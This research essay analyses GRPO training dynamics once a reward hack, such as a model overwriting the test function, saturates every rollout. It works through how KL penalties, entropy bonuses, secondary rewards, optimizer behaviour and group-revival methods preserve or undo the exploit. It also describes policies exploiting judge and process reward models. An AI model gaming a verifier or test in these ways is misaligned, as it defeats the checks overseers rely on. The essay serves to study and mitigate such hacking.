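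But the stall preserves the hacks along with the remaining correct answers, even when hacks are a large majority. Lochab and colleagues point out that once every response is accepted, any mix of accepted responses is equally good for the objective, so the reward does not push the model from one mix to another.

The effect on preservation seems more important in practice, at least for exploits that work reliably. By the time nearly every rollout passes, such an exploit has usually had many updates to gain on honest attempts, as it did in the digit experiment. The stall then helps only by preserving whatever correct answers remain.

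The share of correct answers that remains matters if someone later repairs the verifier. At a hacked share of 60 percent, about 98 percent of all-pass groups of eight would contain both hacks and correct answers, so the repair would create reward differences within groups almost immediately. At the 97.8 percent measured in the digit experiment, about 16 percent of groups would contain both. At 99.9 percent, fewer than 1 percent would, and the policy would seldom produce the correct answers that training needs to reinforce.

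## What still changes the policy when the reward no longer does

A stalled mix of hacks and correct answers stays fixed only if nothing besides the reward changes the weights, and in most runs something else does. The objective may also include a KL penalty, small secondary rewards or an entropy bonus. The optimizer's updates still depend on earlier gradients, and training on prompts that haven't saturated keeps changing the weights that all prompts share. Most of these influences don't depend on which accepted answers are correct.

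### Where the KL penalty leads

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, points out that the KL penalty stays active in a group whose rollouts all pass. To see where it leads, suppose that a trainer maximizes the expected reward minus β times the exact divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO would have this optimum if it used the exact divergence and did not divide by the standard deviation.

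When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so hacks and correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If that model writes one hack for every 20 correct answers, the hacked share q at the optimum is about 5 percent. The penalty could therefore, in principle, reverse the whole shift towards hacks that happens during training.

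But this assumes that the model can adjust correct answers and failed attempts separately. Suppose it can only choose between a hack that always passes and an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s. At the optimum, the log-odds of hacking are then (1 − s)/β above their reference value. If honest attempts always fail, the increase is 1/β, or 25 at *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04. (Dr. GRPO with groups of eight gives 7/8 of that, or about 22.) The table applies the formula to a reference model that hacks 0.09 percent of the time, like the one in *Steering RL Training*.

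| Success rate of honest attempts | Hack rate at the optimum, β = 0.04 | Hack rate at the optimum, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 1.1% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 95% |

A penalty of 0.04 could therefore hold back an exploit on easy prompts but not on hard ones. A penalty of 0.001, the weight in Wu and Tang's runs, is too weak to do so on either.

### The penalty that GRPO actually applies

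GRPO estimates the divergence at each token as x − log x − 1, where x is again the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of this estimate corresponds to the divergence from the reference model to the policy, which is the reverse of the intended one.

Differentiating the estimate shows that the penalty acts on each token like an extra advantage of β(x − 1). For a token that the policy favors far more than the reference model does, x is close to 0 and the extra advantage is close to −β, or −0.04. That is small compared with the −2.65 that GRPO gives a single failure grouped with seven hacks. The penalty also has little effect on a hack that the policy already chooses almost every time, because the log-probability of a near-certain choice barely changes when the weights change.

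Most of the pull comes from the rare honest attempts. If the policy starts an honest attempt only 1 percent of the time and the reference model nearly always starts one, x is about 100. The penalty then adds about +4 (0.04 × 99) at the token where the honest attempt departs from the hack, which outweighs the −2.65 from the reward. The two terms cancel when the policy starts honest attempts 1.5 percent of the time. The next table gives the balance, calculated rather than measured, for groups of eight if honest attempts always fail and one token decides between an honest attempt and the hack.

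| β | Honest attempts left, GRPO | Honest attempts left, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.11% |

GRPO's own penalty preserves more honest attempts than the exact divergence would, but the policy still hacks at least 95 percent of the time. With Dr. GRPO and a β of 0.04, about 31 percent of the groups would remain mixed. The rewards in those groups would still favor the hack, and the penalty would only cancel that push. This version of the penalty also keeps the reference ratio of hacks to correct answers if the model can adjust each response separately, because both have the same average advantage.

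Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO with an exact divergence, assuming that each round of training finds the best policy for that round's advantages. The acceptance rate p then follows the rule

log-odds(next p) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + ε))

where p_ref is the reference model's acceptance rate and ε is a small constant. The square root is at most about 0.5, so the rise is at least about 2/β, or 50 at a β of 0.04. As p approaches 1, the square root shrinks and the rise becomes even larger. Training therefore relaxes its hold on the policy just as an exploit saturates. Mroueh proves that any fixed point of this rule lies above p_ref, and finds that p = 1 is almost always one. In every round, all accepted responses keep their reference ratio.

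Real runs stop well short of such optima. When Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a β of 0.1, average success on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent, whereas the rule would have brought nearly every question the model sometimes solved close to 100 percent. The formulas describe the objective's optimum, but a run with shared weights and a limited number of steps may end up elsewhere.

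### A run in which only the penalty was left

Mukherjee's blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an experiment that accidentally isolated the KL penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, and lost a point for every character above or below that length. Each group had eight completions, and the KL coefficient β was 0.001. Within the first 1% of a pass through the data, the model began to fill the 256-token limit with random numbers. All eight completions then had the same length and reward, so every advantage was zero.

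By then the KL divergence was high. With only the KL penalty's gradient left, the divergence fell quickly and stayed around 0.05 for the rest of the run, while the reward remained flat. Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, though the completions earned a poor reward. That makes the case closer to an all-fail group than to a saturated exploit, but the update is the same in both.

The policy did not return to writing summaries as the KL divergence fell, probably because the penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities given the text the policy has already written. After fifty random digits, the reference model also assigns high probability to more digits, so most of the completion adds little to the penalty. If 0.05 is an average per token, the total is about 13 over 256 tokens, and a typical completion would still be several hundred thousand times as likely under the trained model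 as under the reference model. A fall in KL divergence during a stall is therefore not a reliable sign of recovery.

### When regularization dominates the update

The KL penalty can also do harm. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a family of open reasoning models, warns that groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward still contribute to the KL and entropy terms, which raises those terms' relative weight and may destabilize training. If nine tenths of the groups in a batch are like this, they add nothing to the average reward gradient, but the penalty still acts on every group. The Skywork team removed such groups from its batches and dropped the KL penalty, which had held back performance in the later stages of training.

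*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) measured this imbalance in agents that act over several turns. Prompts were sorted into six equal sets by how much the rewards varied within each group. The reward gradient grew from the lowest set to the highest, while the gradient of the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six. Where rewards varied least, the KL and entropy terms made up nearly the whole update.

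They link this to a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies between samples but no longer depends on the prompt. To detect it, they check whether a piece of reasoning is more probable under its own prompt than under the others in the batch. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1 percent of the puzzles when trained on the quarter whose rewards varied most, and 11.0 percent when trained on the quarter whose rewards varied least. Its scores on their measure of dependence on the prompt were 0.95 and 0.73, respectively.

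This is moderate evidence that regularization without a reward signal degrades reasoning. The runs on low-variance prompts also had less to learn from, which would lower their success rate even if the penalty did no damage. The tasks had no known exploit, so the result doesn't show how quickly a hack that every rollout uses would turn into a template. Many hacks are already templates, since the same overwritten test function works on every problem.

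### Small secondary rewards at full strength

Many trainers add a small bonus for format or brevity to the main reward. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group pass by hacking, and the shortest one earns an extra 0.01. Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.00875 and each of the others −0.00125. GRPO divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation, about 0.0033, which gives +2.65 and −0.38, the same advantages that a single pass among seven failures would produce. Making the bonus ten times smaller would not change them, unless the bonus became comparable to the constant in GRPO's denominator.

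What happens to the hack therefore depends on what the bonus rewards. A bonus for brevity makes hacks shorter and discourages any remaining correct solutions if they are longer. A bonus that real solutions earn more often than hacks would favor those solutions and could undo the exploit at nearly full speed.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how destructive such amplification can be. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They earned 10 points for success and at most 0.1 per episode for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, every rollout in many groups failed, so the differences in their rewards came mostly from the predictions.

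The models trained with this reward learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend across the weights, and final success was at most 1 percent. The advantages could exceed 2.65 because the software normalized over as many as 200 single steps instead of four whole episodes. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of a run without the prediction reward, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse.

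The same algebra applies to all-pass groups, but the damage should be more limited. A model whose responses all fail can pursue the secondary reward without losing any of the main reward. If the other responses in a group pass, however, a response that fails the verifier in pursuit of the secondary reward makes the group mixed, and the main reward then penalizes that response. A secondary reward can therefore move a saturated policy freely only among responses that the verifier accepts.

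*GDPO*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), changes the order of operations. It normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the trainer's weights, adds them up, and then normalizes across the whole batch. If a brevity reward of 0 or 1 has a weight of 0.01, then in the group with one short hack, the main reward adds nothing to that hack's score before the batch normalization, and the brevity reward adds 2.65 × 0.01, or about 0.03.

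GDPO protects a partly saturated batch from amplified bonuses but not a fully saturated one. If most other groups are mixed, the standard deviation of the batch is near 1 and the bonus's contribution stays small. If every group has saturated, the standard deviation is about 0.01, and the last step enlarges the advantage to 2.65 again. The protection also requires the bonus to be small because of its weight. If the raw brevity reward were 0 or 0.01, the first normalization would already enlarge it.

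Removing the division by the standard deviation also has a drawback. In a tool-calling task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GRPO without it matched ordinary GRPO at making correct calls but never reliably learned the required format. GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, did better on both. These experiments had no known exploit. Li and colleagues found that under MO-GRPO, which also normalizes each reward separately, an easier reward still displaced correctness.

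### Adam after a long silence

Most trainers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which both adjust the size of each step to the size of recent gradients. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. The constants β₁ and β₂, commonly 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the two averages change and are unrelated to the KL weight.

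After the last nonzero gradient, AdamW's momentum term m decays gradually, so the weights keep moving for another ten or twenty steps. If the gradient had been steady, each weight moves by a total of about nine times the learning rate. Weight decay also continues, but with a learning rate of one millionth and a decay of 0.01, it shrinks the weights by only about 0.01 percent over ten thousand steps.

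A bigger disturbance can come when a rare mixed group ends a long silence. If both averages have faded to zero, a new gradient g makes m equal to 0.1g and v equal to 0.001g². The first step is then

0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2 learning rates

whatever the size of g, so long as it is well above Adam's own small constant. The average m fades over the following steps, so this one gradient moves the weight by about 32 learning rates altogether. With β₂ at 0.95, the first step is only about 0.45 learning rates and the total about 6.

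When nearly every rollout exploits the loophole, the large step would usually strengthen the exploit. Because the step is computed from a single group, it could also change unrelated behavior somewhat randomly.

However, such a step requires a very long run of zero gradients. With β₂ at 0.999, v shrinks by only about 0.1% per step. If the gradients before the run of zeros were as large as the new one, the first step after it would exceed one learning rate only if the run had lasted about 4,700 steps. Most of the recorded exploit runs lasted 200 to 500 steps. The gradient must also be zero across the whole batch, since a KL gradient or a mixed group from any other prompt keeps v from decaying. The effect is therefore a risk in long runs on fully saturated data, but it can't explain much in the short experiments.

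Adam's rescaling also affects the KL penalty. When the penalty is the only gradient left and the older gradients have faded, its weight β cancels out of m/√v, so a weight of 0.001 moves the policy about as fast as a weight of 0.04. This may have contributed to the rapid fall in Mukherjee's run.

### Updates from other prompts

A saturated prompt contributes no reward gradient of its own, but updates from other prompts still change how the model responds to it. A step along the update g changes the log-probability of a response y in proportion to the dot product of g and ∇log π(y). If two prompts are similar enough for this product to be large, training on one also changes the model's behavior on the other. In *Steering RL Training*, for example, the model also hacked on held-out problems, which had never contributed an update.

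The effect on a hacked prompt depends on what the other prompts reinforce. If they share the loophole and some of their rollouts still fail, their updates favor the hack on every prompt. If they have a sound verifier or no loophole, their updates favor honest attempts, some of which may also appear on the hacked prompt.

On the saturated prompt, the reward penalizes only honest attempts that fail. In the one-parameter policy described earlier, GRPO with groups of eight raises the log-odds of hacking by about 2.65 times the share of failures per update. If other prompts lower the log-odds by 0.01 per update, the two effects balance when about 0.4 percent of rollouts fail. Transfer this strong would keep the prompt from saturating completely, but it would not displace the hack on a problem the model rarely solves.

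The damage from a collapse on one kind of task may carry over only weakly to others. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares models before and after their training on mathematics collapsed, using tests of coding and general knowledge. Models that had learned to give the most common answer scored about the same as before, while those that had learned to maximize their own certainty or minimize their entropy got worse. This is probably because the first group changed mainly what they wrote in the answer box, whereas the second concentrated their probability on a small set of tokens, which affects everything a model writes.

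### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible tokens, and trainers add it to keep rollouts diverse. It is far too weak to stop the policy from choosing a hack that always passes over an honest attempt that always fails. Between these two options, a bonus with weight α acts like an exact KL penalty whose reference model picks each half the time, so the log-odds of hacking settle at about 1/α, or 100 for a weight of 0.01.

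Nothing counteracts the entropy bonus where more varied output doesn't lower the reward. Once a rollout has overwritten the test function, the verifier may accept whatever the model writes as its solution, including nonsense. The bonus can then make the solution worse by making it more and more random, while the hack stays in place and every rollout still passes.

The right weight for an entropy or KL term is hard to find even without an exploit. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes the entropy term as highly sensitive to its coefficient and the training data, so the team adjusted the coefficient during training to keep entropy above a target. Wang, Gui and colleagues found that pushing entropy too high made training unstable and ruined performance. Strengthening or weakening the entropy and KL terms changed how varied the reasoning was but rarely made it depend more on the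 prompt.

### Collapse before the signal vanishes

Policy collapse and a loss of learning signal often appear together, so it is easy to confuse cause and effect. In training on majority votes, for example, the reward itself drives the collapse. This method rewards rollouts for matching the group's most common answer, so it needs no answer key. If all rollouts give the same answer, right or wrong, they all earn full reward.

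Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an agreement reward, using RLOO with 32 rollouts per prompt and a KL weight of 0.001. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with labels kept improving. As accuracy fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence both jumped. The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

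While the model was collapsing, its rollouts still gave different answers to many questions, so their rewards differed and the advantages were not zero. These advantages pushed the model towards a single answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. The advantages disappeared only once the collapse had made the rollouts unanimous, and without their gradient the model stayed where it was. A KL weight of 0.001 did not prevent this.

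The random text before the answer fits the same account, because the reward depended only on the final answer and didn't favor sensible reasoning. But in the runs that *Co-rewarding* examines, most of the reasoning stayed well structured and only the boxed answer was wrong. Rollouts can therefore give the same wrong answer without their text becoming incoherent, and how coherent the text is at saturation may depend on details of the run.

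Models can also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the verifier. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Training software often generates rollouts with one program and computes gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch grew during training, and correcting its effect on the objective slowed the growth and improved test scores. In the paper's equations, the distortion of each token's contribution is multiplied by the token's advantage, which is zero when every rollout in a group gets the same reward, so this kind of damage must occur while rewards within groups still differ.

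Preventing a collapse is easier than reversing it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) models majority-vote training on one question with ten possible answers and 16 rollouts, and adds a term that pulls the policy towards giving all answers equal probability. When the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, only collapsed policies are stable if the term's strength is below 0.363, and only spread-out policies are stable if it is above 0.766. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting policy, so a strength of 0.5 could keep an undecided policy from collapsing but would not reverse an existing collapse. If GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation but not the added term, the strength needed to reverse a collapse roughly doubles.

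In tests of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems, a bonus for rare answers, added to the reward before the division, prevented collapse. It also kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a correct answer available but can't make it the most probable one.

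A saturated exploit is easier to recover from than a majority-vote collapse in one respect, because a pass/fail verifier still accepts correct answers. Majority voting gives no reward to a correct answer that disagrees with the rest, so training suppresses it whenever it appears. With the verifier, if exploration brings correct answers back, training suppresses only the failed attempts that tend to come with them.

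## What methods for reviving equal-reward groups do to a hacked group

Many researchers treat a group with equal rewards as wasted computation and have looked for ways to learn from it. A trainer can replace the group, change the baseline so that the advantages are no longer zero, make the model produce different rollouts, or score the rollouts on something besides passing. The published gains come from mathematics and tool-use tasks with sound checkers. No published experiment appears to have tested dynamic sampling, virtual rewards, the Sign advantage or deliberately wrong rollouts on a model that already uses a known exploit in every rollout. The effects on a hacked group described below are therefore calculated from each method's formula.

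### Gains on problems that a model already solves

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared most of these ideas in one experiment. They selected about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, so most groups in training would be all-pass. They trained two Qwen3 models on these problems with eight rollouts per group. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

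| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO, sampling temperature 1.5 instead of 1 | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO, two artificial zero rewards per group | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| GRPO, three artificial zero rewards per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| GRPO, two deliberately wrong rollouts per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| GRPO, added score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
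| GRPO, added score from a judge of reasoning quality | 30.01 | 38.23 |

Ordinary GRPO still improved the larger model by three points, probably because a model that solves a problem eight times in a row can fail on a later attempt. Deliberately wrong rollouts produced the largest gains in both models. Over three random seeds, the smaller model averaged 32.0 with them and 29.4 with ordinary GRPO (standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4). That gain looks reliable, but differences of less than a point elsewhere in the table could easily be noise.

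### Replacing the group

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, with plain GRPO and 50 percent with all of DAPO's changes. Dynamic sampling was the last change and raised the score from 42 to 50 percent, though its share of the gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

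He et al. measured a smaller benefit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 65.0 percent on MATH after GRPO and 68.3 percent with dynamic sampling, which used 1.8 times as much compute. Dropping the equal-reward groups without replacing them gave 67.1 percent with no extra compute.

If all eight rollouts overwrite the test function, dynamic sampling discards them. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, so the hack stays, just as under ordinary GRPO. But dynamic sampling also fills the rest of the batch with mixed groups. When an exploit is close to saturation, most of these groups contain seven hacks and one failed honest attempt, so they reinforce the hack.

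Dynamic sampling removes the slowdown calculated earlier for the one-parameter policy, where each tenfold reduction in failures took ten times as many updates as the one before. Every update now includes a group with a failure and so raises the log-odds of hacking by about 0.33. Each tenfold reduction therefore takes about seven updates, no matter how rare failures are.

With dynamic sampling, the trainer still has to sample the same number of rollouts to find those failures. Going from 1 percent failures to 0.1 percent takes about 340 groups with or without it, but dynamic sampling puts the useful ones into seven updates. If the acceptance rate is exactly 1 on every prompt, the batch never fills, so the trainer needs a limit on how long to keep sampling.

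Correct answers also disappear in fewer updates. In the earlier example with three possible responses, their share fell from 17 to 7 percent over about 500 updates with exact gradients, as rejected responses became rarer. Groups with exactly one failure move that policy along the same path in about four updates, averaged over sampling. In a run with a fixed number of updates, a stall that would have preserved some correct answers may therefore come too late.

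The replacement groups can also come from prompts where not every rollout uses the exploit yet. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems with loopholes. In most runs, the loophole was the overwritable test function. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Hacking began earlier when the easy prompts came first than it did with many other orders. They suggest that the later, harder prompts produce too few correct solutions to compete with the hack. Dynamic sampling might have a similar effect, since it discards the prompts that a model always solves and leaves a harder mixture.

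Whether this makes hacking worse depends on the verifier for the remaining prompts. If it scores them correctly, a fuller batch reinforces honest solutions, and some of that effect may carry over to the hacked prompts. Yao and colleagues did not list dynamic sampling among the differences between their DAPO runs and GRPO, so those runs don't answer the question.

### Changing the baseline

Other methods keep the group and calculate its advantages differently. AVSPO, the method that He and colleagues propose, adds virtual rewards to a unanimous group before computing the mean and standard deviation. These are just numbers with no text attached, so they change the advantages of the real rollouts but receive no update themselves. In an all-pass group, K virtual rewards are spaced evenly between 0 and 1. A single one is 0.5, which lowers the group's mean to 0.944 and gives each real rollout an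 advantage of

(1 − 0.944) / 0.157 ≈ +0.35

Zero-padding, which Yang and colleagues tested, adds rewards of 0 instead. The Sign advantage, from Nie and colleagues, sets A = 2r − 1 regardless of the rest of the group, so every pass gets +1 and every failure gets −1. The next table shows what each method does to eight hacks that all pass.

| Method | Advantage of each hack |
|---|---|
| GRPO or Dr. GRPO | 0 |
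| AVSPO, one virtual reward | +0.35 |
| AVSPO, eight virtual rewards | +0.81 |
| Zero-padding, two zeros | +0.47 |
| Zero-padding, eight zeros | +0.97 |
| Sign | +1 |

The zero-padding figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rewards, as Yang and colleagues do.

AVSPO sets K from the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of unanimous groups in the batch. For groups of eight, K is eight times the square root of that rate, rounded up. Once more than about 77 percent of groups are unanimous, K reaches eight and AVSPO reinforces the hacks most strongly.

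All of these methods reinforce whatever the model sampled. In the one-parameter policy, where honest attempts always fail, an all-hack group with advantage a raises the log-odds of hacking by a(1 − p). With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO already raises the log-odds by an average of 2.65(1 − p) through mixed groups. AVSPO at full strength adds 0.81(1 − p), so the last failures disappear about 30 percent faster. The Sign advantage raises the log-odds by 2(1 − p) in total, half of it from all-hack groups, so it would remove the last failures slightly more slowly than GRPO.

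The effect is different if no failures remain and the only alternative to the hack is a correct solution. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, hacks made up 97.8 percent of accepted responses by the end. Suppose a policy chooses between one hack and one correct solution in this proportion, and both pass. With the Sign advantage, an all-hack group raises the hack's log-odds by 0.022. A group with seven hacks and one correct solution lowers them by 0.103, nearly five times as much, but all-hack groups make up 84 percent of the total, and the changes cancel on average across all groups.

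Ordinary GRPO would leave this mix of correct and hacked solutions unchanged, whereas a fixed baseline lets it drift randomly. Because nothing in the calculation favors correct solutions, they might become more common by luck, or so rare that the model stops producing them.

### What the Sign advantage proves about failing groups

The main argument for the Sign advantage concerns groups in which every rollout fails. Each rollout then gets −1, and Nie and colleagues prove that the average effect is to make success more likely. Averaged over failing responses, ∇log π equals ∇log(1 − p), which is −∇p / (1 − p). The chance that all G rollouts fail is (1 − p)^G, so all-fail groups contribute an average update of

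−1 × (1 − p)^G × (−∇p / (1 − p)) = (1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p

This is 1/G times the gradient of 1 − (1 − p)^G, the probability that at least one of G rollouts passes. The proof assumes independent sampling and leaves out the clip and the KL penalty.

In the theorem, p includes hacks, so any accepted response counts as a success. On a hard prompt where every honest attempt fails, the Sign advantage makes those attempts less likely, which can make an exploit more likely as easily as a real solution. The Sign advantage may therefore help a model discover a loophole sooner, though nobody seems to have tested this. Once a trainer closes the loophole, the same formula gives each hack an advantage of −1, so it can also be used to unlearn an exploit.

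The gains can be large on ordinary problems. With four rollouts per group, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.8 percent on GSM8K with the Sign advantage and 28.4 percent with the baseline that normalizes within groups. The worst of the seven Sign runs scored 64.6 percent, and the best of the seven baseline runs scored 30.6 percent. With eight rollouts per group, the averages were 85.8 percent with Sign and 81.7 percent with the baseline.

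Most of the benefit probably came from all-fail groups, which made up about four fifths of the unanimous groups in the logged baseline run. In the Sign run with the same seed, the share of all-fail groups fell from 70 to 10 percent. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to harder problems. On MATH-500, with eight rollouts per group, runs using the Sign advantage averaged 29.3 percent over three seeds, compared with 32.3 percent for the baseline.

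AVSPO improved average accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO across six models. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separates the two kinds of unanimous group:

| Groups that received virtual rewards | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| none (GRPO) | 58.6% |
| all-correct only | 60.8% |
| all-wrong only | 63.2% |
| both | 67.2% |

Adding virtual rewards to all-correct groups therefore helped somewhat even without the other half of the method. But AVSPO training lowered accuracy on GSM8K for five of the six models, so part of its advantage over GRPO is that it lowered accuracy less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, fell from 86.3 percent to 69.7 percent with AVSPO and to 65.3 percent with GRPO.

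Results from zero-padding are less favorable to reinforcing every answer in an all-correct group. Yang and colleagues tried one, two, three, eight and a random number of zeros on Qwen3-4B, and every version scored below GRPO. Eight zeros produced the largest advantages and the lowest score, 32.36. Their explanation is that padding enlarges the advantages without distinguishing one successful rollout from another.

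EP-GRPO, from Yu and colleagues, gives different tokens in a rollout different signals. It bases each token's signal on how the policy's confidence in that token compares with the reference model's, and takes the sign from the outcome. If all rewards in a group are equal, the sign comes from the raw reward. In an accepted rollout, the tokens that training has made more likely than in the reference model get the strongest reward. When the rollout is a hack, those tokens would include the ones that overwrite the test function.

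### Changing the rollouts

A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose one token determines whether a rollout is a hack or an honest attempt, and the model produces the hack 99.9 percent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, it would produce the hack about 99.0 percent of the time. The share of groups of eight rollouts with at least one honest attempt would rise from 0.8 to 7.7 percent.

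Honest attempts sampled at a higher temperature help only if they earn more reward than the hack. A correct solution among seven hacks earns the same reward as they do, so the group's rewards stay equal. A failed attempt in its place gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO. On hard problems, most honest attempts fail, so a higher temperature mainly produces more honest attempts that training suppresses.

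Larger groups have the same drawback, and they can also help an exploit get started. When a hack is so rare that a group seldom contains two, and all other rollouts fail, GRPO raises the hack's log-odds in the one-parameter policy by an average of about h√(G − 1) per update, where h is the hack's share of rollouts and G is the group size. That is about 3.9h for groups of 16 and 7.9h for groups of 64. Under Dr. GRPO, the average is close to h for both sizes.

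This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that more rollouts per prompt could bring the onset of hacking earlier, in a comparison of 16, 32 and 64. They attribute this to a better chance of sampling a rare hack, which GRPO then reinforces. These runs are the closest available test of larger groups under a known exploit, but they cover how the exploit spreads, not what larger groups do once it has saturated the policy.

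The most successful method in Yang and colleagues' comparison deliberately generates failed rollouts. The trainer prompts the current model to solve the problem like a student with one subtle misconception, and to reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. Each saturated group then consists of six ordinary rollouts and two of these wrong ones.

The wrong rollouts have to be wrong throughout. When Yang and colleagues kept a correct solution and changed only its final answer, the averages fell to 27.70 for the smaller model and 33.38 for the larger one, both below GRPO's. When they had the model continue from the beginning of a solution towards a chosen wrong answer, the averages were 30.29 and 37.31. Rewards differed within the groups in all three versions, so the content of the failures matters.

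On a math problem with a sound checker, the constructed group contrasts correct reasoning with a misconception. If the model has learned to overwrite the test function, the group may contain six hacks that pass and two honest-looking attempts that fail. Each hack gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The passing rollouts differ from the failing ones most clearly in overwriting the test function, so the update strengthens the hack.

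Supplying two failed honest attempts in every hacked group could be worse than leaving the group alone. In the one-parameter policy, such a group raises the log-odds of hacking by about 0.43, almost entirely by making failed honest attempts less likely. Under ordinary GRPO, this effect fades as the model stops producing failures, but here the trainer keeps supplying them. Correct solutions that begin the same way as the failed attempts would probably become rarer too.

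The model might also respond to the instruction with a wrong program that still overwrites the test function. The verifier would accept it, and all the rewards in the group would still be equal. If the trainer instead gave that program zero reward without running the verifier, the updates to the probability of overwriting the function would roughly cancel, because all eight rollouts overwrite it and their advantages sum to zero.

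*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes the model on successful and failed tool-use sessions, each labeled with a marker for high or low reward. During GRPO, it samples one of the two markers for each rollout, so a group is more likely to contain both good and bad attempts. In the final test, it always uses the high-reward marker.

With the same fine-tuning, this raised accuracy from 73.75 to 85.00 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.25 to 48.75 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages imply a test set of 80 tasks, so the Llama gain is two tasks. If an exploitable verifier had assigned the labels, the high-reward marker would label hacks as well as real successes, and the low-reward marker would produce failed honest attempts.

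### Adding information that the verifier lacks

Methods that only rescale rewards can't rank a correct solution above a hack when both pass. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the GRPO advantage in a mixed group always increases with the reward, regardless of any quality the reward leaves out. Changing the baseline can enlarge the advantages of both responses, but ranking the correct one higher requires a score that differs between them.

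A second reward, such as a judge model's rating, can separate rollouts that earned the same original reward. If the judge rates one real solution slightly above seven hacks that it rates equally, the real solution gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But if all eight rollouts are hacks, training favors the hacks that the judge rates highest.

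The judge's weight must also be large enough to make up for honest attempts that fail. Suppose that the total reward is 1 for passing plus λ times a judge's score between 0 and 1, that hacks always pass, and that honest attempts pass with probability s. Honest attempts earn more than hacks on average only if

λ × (judge's score for honest attempts − judge's score for hacks) > 1 − s

Yang and colleagues gave the judge's score a weight of 0.5. On the 0-to-1 scale assumed here, even a perfect judge at that weight could favor honest attempts only if they succeeded more than half the time. If they succeeded 20 percent of the time, the weight would have to exceed 0.8. A heavier weight protects against the first exploit but gives the model more to gain from exploiting the judge.

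Models do exploit such judges. *VeriGate* (2026) studies process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. When one of these served as the reward, its score rose rapidly while the verifier's reward stayed almost flat, because the policy had learned to write steps that the process model scores highly. VeriGate uses the process model only when the verifier provides no learning signal, which made the policy much less prone to this problem. The test used hard prompts, on which the verifier's reward stayed close to zero under every method. In a group where every rollout uses the same exploit, only the process model would rank the rollouts under this rule, and there would be no sound verifier to show whether the policy was exploiting the process model.

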